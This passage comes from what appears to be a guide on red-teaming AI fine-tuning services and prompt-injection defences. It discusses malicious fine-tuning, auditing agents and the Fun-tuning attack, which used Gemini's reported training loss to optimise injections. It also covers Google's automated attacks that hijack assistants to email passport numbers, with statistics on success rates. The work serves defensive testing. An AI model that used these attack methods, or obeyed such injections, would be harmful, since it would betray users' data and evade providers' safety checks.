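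| Data whose harm no single example shows | The post-training check blocks the model | Both checks pass it |
| Ordinary customer data | The job succeeds, and the model refuses as often as before | Refusals weaken slightly and nobody notices |
| Innocent data on alarming subjects, such as medicine or computer security | The job succeeds | The filter rejects an honest customer |

The amount of data and the training settings also matter. Murphy and colleagues varied them on two small open models, which generally became more harmful with a larger share of harmful examples, more passes through the data, and larger adjustments to the weights at each step. A service that is safe at its default settings may be unsafe at others, so the provider should test the extremes of any setting customers can change.

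Fine-tuning three times on each of two versions of the six datasets would take 36 jobs. At $120 a job, the average that one research team paid OpenAI, this would cost $4,320. The company with the email assistant could run these jobs in the third week suggested for it earlier. Its innocent datasets should include the complaints, medical appointments and angry exchanges found in real mailboxes.

A graded set has the limits of any static test set, especially if the provider also used it to build the filter. Someone who did not work on the filter should therefore write some of the harmful datasets, keep them secret until the test, and revise them after seeing which ones the service rejects.

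### Testing the resulting models

The provider next runs its usual safety tests on every model the jobs produced. It needs to compare the results with those of the original model and of a copy trained on ordinary data. Without that copy, testers could not tell the effect of a malicious dataset from the slight loss of refusals that almost any training may cause. The provider also needs to repeat each job, because fine-tuning makes safety results less consistent.

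Ordinary test questions can miss a successful attack, because some attacks leave a model that behaves normally until someone uses the wording or format it learned to respond to. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) confirmed that all eight attacks they had collected worked. Yet some of the attacked models looked relatively safe when the researchers asked them a standard set of 330 harmful questions in plain form.

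Testers who wrote the malicious dataset know what triggers the behaviour, so they should test each model with both plain questions and questions in the attacker's format. The plain questions show what a routine check would find, and the others show what the attacker would get. If the results differ greatly, passing the routine check is not good evidence that a model is safe.

A refusal test also doesn't measure how capable the model is. An attack that removes every refusal but leaves the model incoherent is less dangerous than one that preserves its skills, so the provider should rerun its usual capability tests. The software or person judging the answers will also make mistakes, which matter more when the differences between models are small.

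### Testing the checks separately and together

In the first round, the provider runs every dataset through the data filter without training anything. This takes little compute, so the provider can try hundreds of variations and count the rejections. Egler and colleagues ran the data from their attacks through OpenAI's public moderation software, which flagged nothing in most of the datasets. In one dataset that was 99% harmless, it flagged some examples, but all of them came from the harmless part. One was a passage explaining that most people fear death without knowing what it is. A tester who recorded only whether the filter flagged anything would have wrongly concluded that it had detected the attack.

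Wrongful rejections need as much attention as missed attacks. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's customer forum, a customer complains that the service rejected clean data as unsafe and did not explain why. The complaint is unverified, but harmless datasets in the graded set would let testers measure how often such rejections happen.

In the second round, the provider switches off the filter and trains on every file, so that the filter does not hide weaknesses in the post-training check.

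A check can change without the customer's knowledge. Another forum post, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, describes a dataset that passed OpenAI's post-training check and later failed it with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. This report is also unverified, but a provider should still rerun the whole graded set after changing either check, as it would after retraining the model.

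In the final round, both checks are on and the testers work through ordinary customer accounts. Many more malicious datasets can get through than the separate test results suggest. Suppose the filter misses 10% of malicious datasets and the post-training check misses 20%. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 2% of the datasets would get past both. But if the check also missed every dataset that the filter missed, the figure would be 10%. Data designed to look harmless may well get past both, so the provider has to measure the combined miss rate directly.

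Only the final round shows what an attacker can learn by trying repeatedly. Microsoft tells customers which categories of harm caused a rejection, and does not charge them for the rejected job. Both policies help honest customers, but they also help an attacker who adjusts the data and resubmits it. The testers should therefore be free to do the same, and should record how many attempts they needed and whether anyone noticed. They should also list every figure the service reports during training, because an attacker may be able to use the loss values against the original model.

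Even this round doesn't test what happens after a customer starts using the model. Monitoring the model's conversations may catch some of the attacks that got through, but Davies and colleagues showed that judging conversations one at a time has the same limits as judging training examples one at a time.

### What an auditing agent can detect

Egler and colleagues built a more flexible check, an auditing agent that investigates each fine-tuning job before the customer can use the resulting model. The agent, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4), can read training examples, question the original and fine-tuned models side by side, run a standard safety test, and write code. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

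Unlike a fixed check, the agent can use what it finds in the data. When it notices a strange pattern in the training examples, it can ask the new model a harmful question in the same format. The original model typically refuses or gives a confused reply, while the new one answers. The agent sometimes worked out hidden formats this way from only a few examples.

The researchers tested eight attacks from earlier research and five innocent training jobs, auditing each one 20 times. A provider has to choose the score at which it raises the alarm. The table shows the share of audits of malicious jobs in which the agent detected the attack when the researchers set that score to allow false alarms in at most 1% or 5% of audits of innocent jobs.

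| What the agent could use | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test only | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| All of its tools except writing code | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of its tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With all of its tools, the agent detected each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. It did worst on an attack whose training data contained no readable hint of its purpose. The average detection rate of 56.2% therefore overstates how well the agent would work as a defence, because a real attacker would choose a method that it usually misses.

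The last two rows also show how uncertain the figures are. Taking away the ability to write code seems to reduce detection from 56.2% to 4.2% in the column for 1% false alarms, but it makes little difference in the other column. With 100 audits of innocent jobs, 1% is a single audit, so one or two high scores for harmless models can change the result completely. Those audits also covered only five models. The true false-alarm rate for a real service, with thousands of different datasets, could easily be several times higher.

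Some of the false alarms were partly right. The agent gave high scores to a model trained on Kashmiri, a language with little written text, and that model did sometimes fail to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful. Flagging it is a mistake if the provider wants to catch malicious customers, but may be correct if the provider wants to keep unsafe models out of use. A provider should decide which goal it has before measuring error rates.

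Egler and colleagues also had ten agents investigate the same job and an eleventh review their reports and investigate further. Given only the training data and the ability to question the models, this group detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for one agent. A basic audit cost about $1, so the group would cost somewhat more than $10 a job, still little compared with the average training cost of $120.

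This method may not scale to much larger datasets. The agent found a handful of harmful examples in a dataset of 1,000 by having another model summarise the data in batches of 100. Google Cloud has accepted up to 10 million text examples in one job, which would take 100,000 such batches. An attacker could also write training data to mislead the agent. The researchers' own attempts to distract it failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

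### Ten attackers among 10,000 jobs

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but most customers are honest. Suppose a service runs 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are malicious, and audits all of them with the full set of tools. It would detect 56.2% of the 10 malicious jobs, or between five and six. It would also raise false alarms on 1% of the 9,990 honest jobs, or about 100. The share of alarms that are correct is

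(0.562 × 10) / (0.562 × 10 + 0.01 × 9,990) = 5.62 / 105.52 ≈ 5.3%.

Honest customers would therefore trigger about 19 of every 20 alarms, and four or five of the attackers would get through. The next table repeats the calculation for other error rates. The last two rows use invented rates to show which improvement would help most.

| Detector | Attackers caught, of 10 | Honest jobs flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
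|---|---|---|---|
| All tools, 1% false alarms | 5.6 | 100 | 5.3% |
| All tools, 5% false alarms | 6.0 | 500 | 1.2% |
| Invented: 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 9.0 | 100 | 8.3% |
| Invented: 56.2% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 5.6 | 10 | 36.0% |

Better detection stops more attackers but hardly makes an alarm more reliable, which requires fewer false alarms. Measuring a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1% would take thousands of audits of innocent jobs, because 100 audits would usually produce no false alarms. The eleven-agent group's record of no false alarms therefore doesn't show that its rate is that low. The true rate could be as high as about 3%, which would mean 300 honest customers flagged.

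Automatically blocking every flagged job would be hard to defend at these rates, because a business that submitted 50 honest jobs in a year would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The audit is more useful for deciding which jobs a person should examine. About one in 19 flagged jobs is malicious, compared with one in 1,000 of all jobs. At two hours per job, one reviewer could examine the roughly 106 flagged jobs in a little over five weeks.

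Repeating the audit would not remove most of the false alarms if the same few unusual datasets cause them each time. But an attacker who can make three attempts has an 82% chance of getting at least one through, if each attempt has an independent 56.2% chance of detection. The provider should therefore treat a confirmed attack as a reason to close the account and look for related ones, instead of just rejecting the file.

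### Testing the worst case

Since some attackers will succeed, the provider also needs to know how much harm they could do. Murphy and colleagues advise companies to assume that all safeguards will fail, and to show before release that the model still could not cause severe harm.

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before its August 2025 release of gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. People can train these models on their own computers, where no data filter or auditor can stop them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

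Besides removing refusals, the researchers trained the model in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. They then compared the results with those of other models.

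The maliciously trained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below "High", the company's threshold for dangerous ability in these fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests of the larger model and agreed that it had not reached High. On most of the biology tests, an existing open model scored about as well or better. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

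This is much stronger evidence than a red team could get by prompting the finished model. Few attackers have OpenAI's expertise or training software, so if its own researchers could not make the model dangerous in these ways, most outsiders probably could not have at the time either.

The test covered only some of the ways people could misuse the model, leaving out fraud, harassment and political manipulation. Success on set tasks is also an imperfect measure of the help a real attacker would get. OpenAI tested with the methods and tools of 2025, but nobody can recall downloaded weights, and attackers can apply better training methods to them for years. The comparison with o3 also has a weakness, because OpenAI could monitor and block people who used o3 but cannot do so with a downloaded model.

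A provider that keeps its weights private has more options after a bad result. Suppose the company with the email assistant trains its model on fraud and finds that the model can write convincing scams and carry on the correspondence afterwards. Because its checks might miss four or five attackers in ten, the company could offer fine-tuning only to customers whose identity it has verified, or only on a less capable model. It could also prevent customer-trained models from sending email.

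## A worked case: the attack through Gemini's fine-tuning interface

A customer can misuse a fine-tuning service without training a harmful model. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) submitted training jobs to Google's fine-tuning service for Gemini models solely to collect the loss figures it reported. They used those figures to build prompt injections that worked on the ordinary Gemini models. Safety tests on the fine-tuned models would not have caught this attack, because each job produced a model practically identical to the original.

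### What the service gave away

A fine-tuning job uses pairs of inputs and desired outputs. Google's service reported the loss at every step so that developers could see whether the model was learning. They could also set the learning rate, which determines how far each step moves the weights.

Labunets and colleagues set the learning rate so low that training barely changed the model, so the reported loss was effectively that of the original model. They submitted an injection as the input and the attacker's chosen reply as the desired output, then used the loss as the optimiser's score. The ordinary Gemini API did not return log-probabilities, and other providers had restricted theirs, but the fine-tuning loss provided nearly the same information.

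Google did not document how it calculated the loss. The researchers therefore compared it with the average log-probabilities that Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses, supplied for the model's own replies. The results fitted the formula

reported loss ≈ *K*(*x*) + *T* × loss(*x*),

where *x* is the input, *T* is the number of tokens in the target output, loss(*x*) is the average loss defined earlier, and *K*(*x*) is an unknown amount that depends only on the input.

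*K* causes errors because it varies with the input, which the attacker keeps changing. Suppose variant A has a *K* of 3.0 and a second term of 12.0, while variant B has a *K* of 3.8 and a second term of 11.5. B is closer to producing the target because its second term is lower, but the service reports the sum of the two terms, so A looks better, at 15.0 against 15.3. With long targets, the second term dominates the sum and such errors matter less.

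To see whether the signal was good enough for short targets, the researchers took three trivia questions and made ten variants of each by adding a random token. They picked the variant with the lowest reported loss and checked where it ranked by log-probability. Over 100 repetitions with new variants, the chosen variant was usually among the best few. That is accurate enough for an optimiser, which makes thousands of comparisons and can tolerate some bad choices.

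The service also shuffled the examples, hiding which loss belonged to which input. However, it used the same order for every job of a given size, so the researchers could work out the order once and reuse it. They got only 7–8% of the positions wrong.

### How much the leak was worth

The researchers took 40 indirect injections, all written by hand, from Purple Llama, Meta's public collection of security tests. In one, a user asks what a piece of Python code does, and a comment in the code instructs the model to give a false answer. The researchers left each injected instruction unchanged and surrounded it with 40 tokens that their program could change. In each of 45 rounds, they used one training job to find the most promising position to change and another to find the best replacement token for it. Each job scored 1,000 variants, so each case took 90 jobs and 90,000 variants, about a third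 as many variants as a standard GCG run.

GPT-4o judged the results, but the questions supplied with the test set were too lenient. For the Python example, the judge only had to decide whether the reply contained the false answer. Gemini sometimes explained what the code really did and added that a comment instructed it to say something else. That reply contains the false answer but also alerts the user to the attack. Labunets and colleagues rewrote the questions so that a reply counted only if it gave the false answer without mentioning any trick.

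The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the 40 cases.

| Model | Hand-written injection alone | Search guided by random numbers | Search guided by the reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |

The middle column shows a control experiment, in which the researchers ran the same search but replaced every loss with a random number. Compared with this control, the leaked signal adds 21.5 percentage points on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 20.7 on Gemini 1.0 Pro. The other 16.3 and 18.8 points of improvement, which would have been credited to the leak without the control, came from adding arbitrary tokens and keeping whichever string did best.

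Choosing the best string also inflates the success rates. The researchers tested the current string 20 times after each round and reported the best round for each case. A real attacker could also test strings privately and send the best one, but the best of 45 scores is partly luck. If all 45 strings worked exactly half the time, the best would typically succeed in about 15 of its 20 tests, an apparent success rate of 75%. Testing the chosen string again would correct for this. The same kind of luck also raised the random search's success rate, so the difference of about 21 points is more reliable than either rate.

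The control needed no signal and took about 15 minutes per case, so a tester with a chat window and a short script could have discovered that random tokens help. The tester would have needed the loss to gain the further 21 points.

Even with the loss, some goals remained difficult. Injections meant to send the user to a fake password-reset page succeeded only about 10% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 20% on Gemini 1.0 Pro. Those meant to produce false answers about code succeeded 40% of the time on Flash and 80% on Pro. Every other category of injection succeeded more than 60% of the time on both models.

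### Cost, time and newer models

Google charged nothing for these training jobs, so the only expense was generating replies to test, which came to less than $10 for the whole study. But the attack was slow. Each job took about 10 minutes on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 40 minutes on Gemini 1.5 Flash, so one case took about 15 hours on the first model and 60 hours on the second. The delay would matter little to a fraudster who needs only one good injection for a popular product.

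Labunets and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they describe their fine-tuning jobs as indistinguishable from honest ones. Few honest customers would submit 1,000 nearly identical examples 90 times, with a learning rate that prevents any learning. A provider that looked for such patterns could probably find them, though an attacker could spread the jobs over several accounts.

The researchers also tried the strings on other Gemini models.

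| Strings found on | Tried on | Hand-written injection alone | Random numbers | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29.5% | 45.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.5% | 53.0% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.5% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 39.5% | 71.5% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.5% | 55.5% | 60.5% |
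| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.0% | 85.5% | 89.0% |

Labunets and colleagues conclude that the attacks transfer well, and the last column supports this. But strings from the random search often did nearly as well. The leak added about 11 points at most, and only half a point when strings moved from Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 1.0 Pro. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the newest model tested, it added about 4. The stronger finding is that this model was easier to attack than its predecessors with each of the three methods. The researchers suggest it may be better at following instructions in general, including injected ones.

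### Google's test with 15 million queries

Google had already tested Gemini 1.5 against optimised injections. According to Labunets and colleagues, Google's 2024 report on the model describes attacks produced by a genetic algorithm with internal access and 15 million queries. These attacks got the model to disclose sensitive information in 0–9% of cases. Labunets and colleagues contrast this with the 65.3% they reached with 90 queries per case, and conclude that optimised injections are still a real risk.

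The conclusion is reasonable, but the figures are not comparable. Google sought a single string that worked in every case, while Labunets and colleagues fitted a new string to each one. Google's attack had to extract private information, whereas many of the Purple Llama cases required only a false answer or a misleading summary. The query counts also measure different things. Each of Labunets and colleagues' 90 queries per case was a training job that scored 1,000 variants, so the 40 cases used 3.6 million variants per model. Google's search was therefore about four times as large, not thousands of times as large.

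But the harder task does not fully explain Google's low rate. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes later tests by Google DeepMind on an early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash. These also looked for one string that would work across many conversations and make the model email the user's passport number to the attacker. Three other search methods found strings that succeeded 82.4%, 84.4% and 97.6% of the time. The model version and scenarios may have differed, but the earlier rate was most likely low because the genetic algorithm was a weak attack. The 0–9% result therefore made the model look much more robust than it was.

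### What Google's automated red team covered

Google DeepMind's red team found its first successful prompt injections by hand. It automated the work because Gemini's replies varied at random and new versions arrived too quickly for people to test each one thoroughly. In January 2025, Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* described the automated test, in which a simulated assistant summarises an email from the attacker while its conversation history contains private information, such as a passport number. The attack succeeds only if the assistant sends that information to the attacker.

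Shi and colleagues report on 12 scenarios, which combine three kinds of private data, two tools (email and calendar) and two text formats. For each scenario, they wrote 2,000 synthetic conversations, developed attacks on some of them and measured success on 500 others, so that an attack string could not succeed just by fitting the conversations used to develop it.

The team used three main search methods. In Actor-Critic, one language model writes injections and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that the target will take the harmful action. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that raise that probability. TAP, a tree search, uses only the target's replies. An attack either sends the passport number or doesn't, so a failure would normally give TAP little guidance. The team therefore scored each reply by how many edits would turn it into the harmful command.

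In every scenario, at least one method succeeded more than 70% of the time against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a highly successful string cost less than $10 to find. TAP did best in 10 of the 12 scenarios, usually with a few thousand queries. A strong attack on this model therefore did not require the fine-tuning leak, and hiding every number would not have stopped an attacker who used the model's replies well.

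The team next tested eight defences in one calendar scenario. It first reused strings found against the undefended model, then ran new searches with each defence switched on. The table gives the success rate of the best of the three methods.

| Defence | How it works | Reused strings | New search |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Shows the model examples of injections | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
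| Paraphrasing | Rewords untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells the model, after the untrusted text, not to reveal private data | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Asks the model whether an attack took place | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Compares the reply with the untrusted text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | Compares the reply with the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

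Six defences did worse against strings from the new search than against reused ones. In-context learning, for example, stopped about a third of the reused strings but almost none of the new ones. The perplexity filter and the retrieved-data classifier appeared to do better against the new search. Shi and colleagues suspect that a defence can disrupt the search while the model remains vulnerable. A real attacker could use either kind of string, so a red team should run both tests and report the higher success rate. For the retrieved-data classifier, reporting only the new search would have given an attack success rate of 14.8% instead of 68.2%.

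Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that its automated red team had generated. On 1,799 prompts with old strings, attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The results were different when attackers searched for new strings.

| Scenario | Search method | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
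| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that without the new searches they would have overestimated the model's robustness, and Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) warns that static tests alone give "a false sense of security". The training worked very well against Beam Search, which, like Labunets and colleagues' attack, adds meaningless tokens to a readable instruction. It worked much less well against TAP's ordinary prose, particularly in the calendar scenario, whose tool was not in the training data. Adding the Warning defence reduced TAP's success rate there from 94.6% to 6.2%. But such a warning may also get in the way when the user wants the assistant to share private information.

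These rates describe the model without the other protections around Google's products. They may still understate what a new kind of attacker could do, because the team used the same three search methods to generate the training data and to test the trained model.

### The fix and its cost

Labunets and colleagues reported the leak to Google on 18 November 2024, and Google restricted the service in early April 2025. It raised the minimum learning rate so that a job could no longer leave the model almost unchanged. It also made the service process at least four examples at a time so that customers could not match a reported loss to a single input.

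Both limits can affect honest developers. The best learning rate depends on the size of the dataset, and low rates often make training more stable. For this reason, Labunets and colleagues doubt that restricting customers' settings is a good general solution, although they do not measure how much worse the resulting models would be. A minimum learning rate would hardly affect developers unless it had to be high enough to exclude useful rates.

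The alternatives are also imperfect. Labunets and colleagues argue that shuffling anew for every job would not prevent the attack, because attackers could still recover the individual losses with more work. Scanning the training data would miss many injections, since a request to summarise a document wrongly need not contain anything harmful. Hiding the loss would work, but honest developers need to see it.

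The new limits applied to this service only until May 2025, when Google retired Gemini 1.5 Flash-001, the last model that customers could fine-tune through the Gemini API. According to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, last updated in November 2025, the company planned to bring fine-tuning back, and customers could still fine-tune models through Vertex AI. The notice does not connect the retirement with the attack.

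Labunets and colleagues demonstrated the attack only on the Gemini API. They also compared the settings of Vertex AI, OpenAI's service and Amazon's service for Claude, and concluded that these did not rule out a similar attack, or had not until recently. OpenAI introduced a minimum learning rate around January 2025, but the researchers do not know why.

### A scope that would have caught the leak

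Google's automated red team already gave some of its simulated attackers access to probabilities. Shi and colleagues partly justify this by citing evidence from Labunets and colleagues that outsiders can approximate the loss. But these simulations do not show where a real attacker would get the probabilities.

Testers who divide the work by surface, as in the plan for the email assistant, can easily miss this kind of leak. One team could test incoming email well and another could test the fine-tuning service well, without either noticing that the fine-tuning service helps an attacker who works through email.

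The plan therefore needs another task: list every number that any service gives to an outsider, and work out what it reveals about the model. For the email assistant, the list might begin like this:

| Service | Number | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| API | Log-probabilities | How likely the model is to give a particular reply |
| Fine-tuning | Training loss | The same, if training barely changes the model |
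| Fine-tuning | Results on a validation file | The same, for a second set of examples chosen by the customer |
| Moderation tool | Score for each type of harm | How close a text is to the point where a filter blocks it |
| Any service | Response time and token count | Whether a filter intervened, or how much hidden reasoning the model did |

The list should include the settings that customers control, since Google's training loss was dangerous only when combined with a very low learning rate. Google Cloud's *Tuning API*, for example, lets customers adjust the learning rate with a multiplier and calculates validation metrics from a file they supply. A tester should list both, although their presence doesn't mean the service has the same weakness.

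For each number the interface returns, testers should check whether an outsider can choose the text it is computed from, whether any setting makes it reflect the original model, whether the outsider can match it to a particular input, and how many such numbers they can get and at what price. In November 2024, Google's training loss met the first three conditions, and an outsider could get 1,000 loss values from a single free job.

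The company can then measure the leak more easily than an outsider, because it has the model's true log-probabilities. Its testers make ten variants of an input, pick the one the exposed number ranks first, and check whether the log-probabilities also rank it first. If the number were useless, the two would match about one time in ten. If they match much more often, the testers run one full search with the exposed number and another with random numbers, then test the chosen strings again. The difference in success shows how much the number helps an attacker.

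Calculating the loss directly on the company's own computers is better than submitting jobs through the service. Each case takes 60 hours through the service, so a search running continuously for two weeks would complete only five.

The third week suggested for the email assistant would give four testers 120 hours. They could spend 10 hours on the list, 30 on comparing rankings and 50 on the searches, leaving 30 for the training jobs planned earlier. Someone also has to update the list whenever a product team adds a score, a chart or a setting, because that team will be thinking about what customers need and may not see the new feature as something to attack.

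## What a test result shows, in numbers

An attack success rate depends on what testers count as a success, how many times they try and how reliable their judge is, so two honest teams can report very different rates for the same model.

### Several rates from the same attempts

Suppose testers try to make the cinema chatbot reveal the endings of five films. They try each of three attacks ten times on every film. The table shows how many of each ten attempts succeeded.

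| Film | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The testers could report any of these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of all attempts that succeeded | 14 of 150, or 9.3% |
| Share of films that attack A revealed within ten attempts | 4 of 5, or 80% |
| Share of films that attack B revealed within ten attempts | 1 of 5, or 20% |
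| Share of films that the best attack for each film revealed | 5 of 5, or 100% |
| Universal jailbreaks, if an attack must work at least once on 75% of films | 1 (attack A) |
| Universal jailbreaks, if an attack must work in most attempts on 75% of films | 0 |

All of these figures are correct. Attack B succeeds more often per attempt than attack A (20% against 8%), but it reveals only one film's ending. The 9.3% helps estimate how often casual attempts succeed. The 100% is closer to the chance of success for someone who wants one particular ending and will try everything. The number of universal jailbreaks matters most if an attacker might publish a method for others to reuse.

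Published research often compares success rates that were measured differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a test by Huang and colleagues, who compared GCG with their own method on Llama 2 13B Chat. Their method varies the settings that control how a model picks its words. They reported that their method succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%. But their method generated 392 replies to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while GCG got a single reply. A request with only a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 attempts too, using the strings it produced during its search.

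The same researchers also sent 160 requests from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with no jailbreak and a setting that made the replies very random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In that other study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88%, though with a different judge. Anyone who reports an attack's success within 50 attempts should therefore also report the success rate from sending the plain request 50 times.

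Even the 83% overstates the danger, because some of the 160 "harmful" requests were harmless. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers found only one where an answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

Readers can easily miss how many attempts a success rate covers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from a tracker that Gray Swan launched in late 2026. Prompt injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, both "within 15 attacks". Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5% in the earlier injection competition counts single attempts, so comparing it with the 2.3% doesn't show that Gemini 4 Argon is weaker.

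### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose a team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. If *p* were higher, all 300 would fail less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on *p*. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3 divided by the number of attempts.

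| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 39% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 92% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost 100% |

If a weakness works once in 200 tries on average, about one in twelve teams that make 500 attempts will miss it. An upper bound of 1% on the success rate can still leave a large risk, because at that rate an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

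The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but they often aren't. For example, the 300 attempts might consist of 30 tries in each of ten scenarios. If attempts within a scenario tend to succeed either nearly every time or never, the team has in effect made only ten observations, and the upper bound on the share of vulnerable scenarios is 26%. A report should therefore state how many different scenarios the team tested as well as the total number of attempts.

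The bound also covers only attacks drawn in the same way as those tested. If one in a million prompts in a huge collection works, a team that draws 300 at random will almost certainly find none that work, and its 1% bound will be true of the collection. An optimiser does not draw at random, so the bound does not apply to it, even if the team draws another 30,000 prompts. In the twelve-defence study, for example, a standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, but an adaptive search usually did.

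CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, describes a similar gap. CAISI tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated office. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model on some of the office tasks and tried them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Running the old attack thousands more times would have measured its success rate more precisely, but would not have shown that another attack could do much better.

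### How success grows with effort

CAISI also measured how often attacks succeed when an attacker keeps trying. It chose five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. On average, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on one attempt and 80% of the time within 25 attempts.

If every attack had an independent 57% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. The success rate over 25 attempts was only 80%, so some combinations of task and attack must have failed nearly every time while others worked quickly. The average success rate for a single attempt is therefore not enough to predict the success rate over repeated attempts.

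Two hypothetical models each comply with 1% of attempts. The first has a 1% chance of complying with any request on each attempt. The second always complies with one request in 100 and never with the rest. After 100 attempts at each request, the first will have complied at least once with about 63% of the requests, and the second with still only 1%.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* reports a milder version of this on Llama 2. Making the replies more random left the success rate on one attempt at about 20%, except at the most extreme settings. But the success rate within 49 attempts rose, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

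*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) studied repetition on a larger scale. Its attack makes a random change to the prompt before every attempt and stops at the first success. Across many models and types of input, the success rate after *N* attempts roughly followed

−log(ASR) = *a* × *N*<sup>−*b*</sup>,

where *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to each model. With invented values of 5 for *a* and 0.3 for *b*, the success rate would be 0.7% on one attempt, 8% within 10, 28% within 100 and 53% within 1,000. The researchers used such curves to forecast results from a tenth as many samples.

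*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that this is a clean law. It attributes the curve's shape to averaging over requests with very different chances of success. If so, forecasting far beyond the number of attempts testers have made is risky, because the curve depends on how many of the remaining requests have a tiny chance of success and how many have none. Testers can't tell the two apart from early attempts.

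Testers can do a safer calculation within the data they already have. If *M* stored attempts at a request include *k* successes, the probability that a random selection of *N* attempts includes at least one success is

1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*),

where C(*M*, *N*) is the number of ways to choose *N* items from *M*. With two successes in 100 attempts, a selection of ten has a 19% chance of including one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which uses this calculation, warns that it predicts an attacker's success only if the attempts are genuinely different. If the prompt stays the same and the software always chooses the most likely token, 1,000 attempts produce the same reply 1,000 times. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of attempts as a check. In its main experiments the typical result was between 0.97 and 1.

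### Forecasting behaviour that never appeared

A test that records only success or failure can't distinguish a query with a one in a thousand chance of producing a harmful output from one with a one in a billion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, instead works out the probability that the model will produce a particular harmful output for each query in a small sample. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones show how quickly high values become rare. The team fits a curve to these largest values and extends it to the much larger number of queries expected after release.

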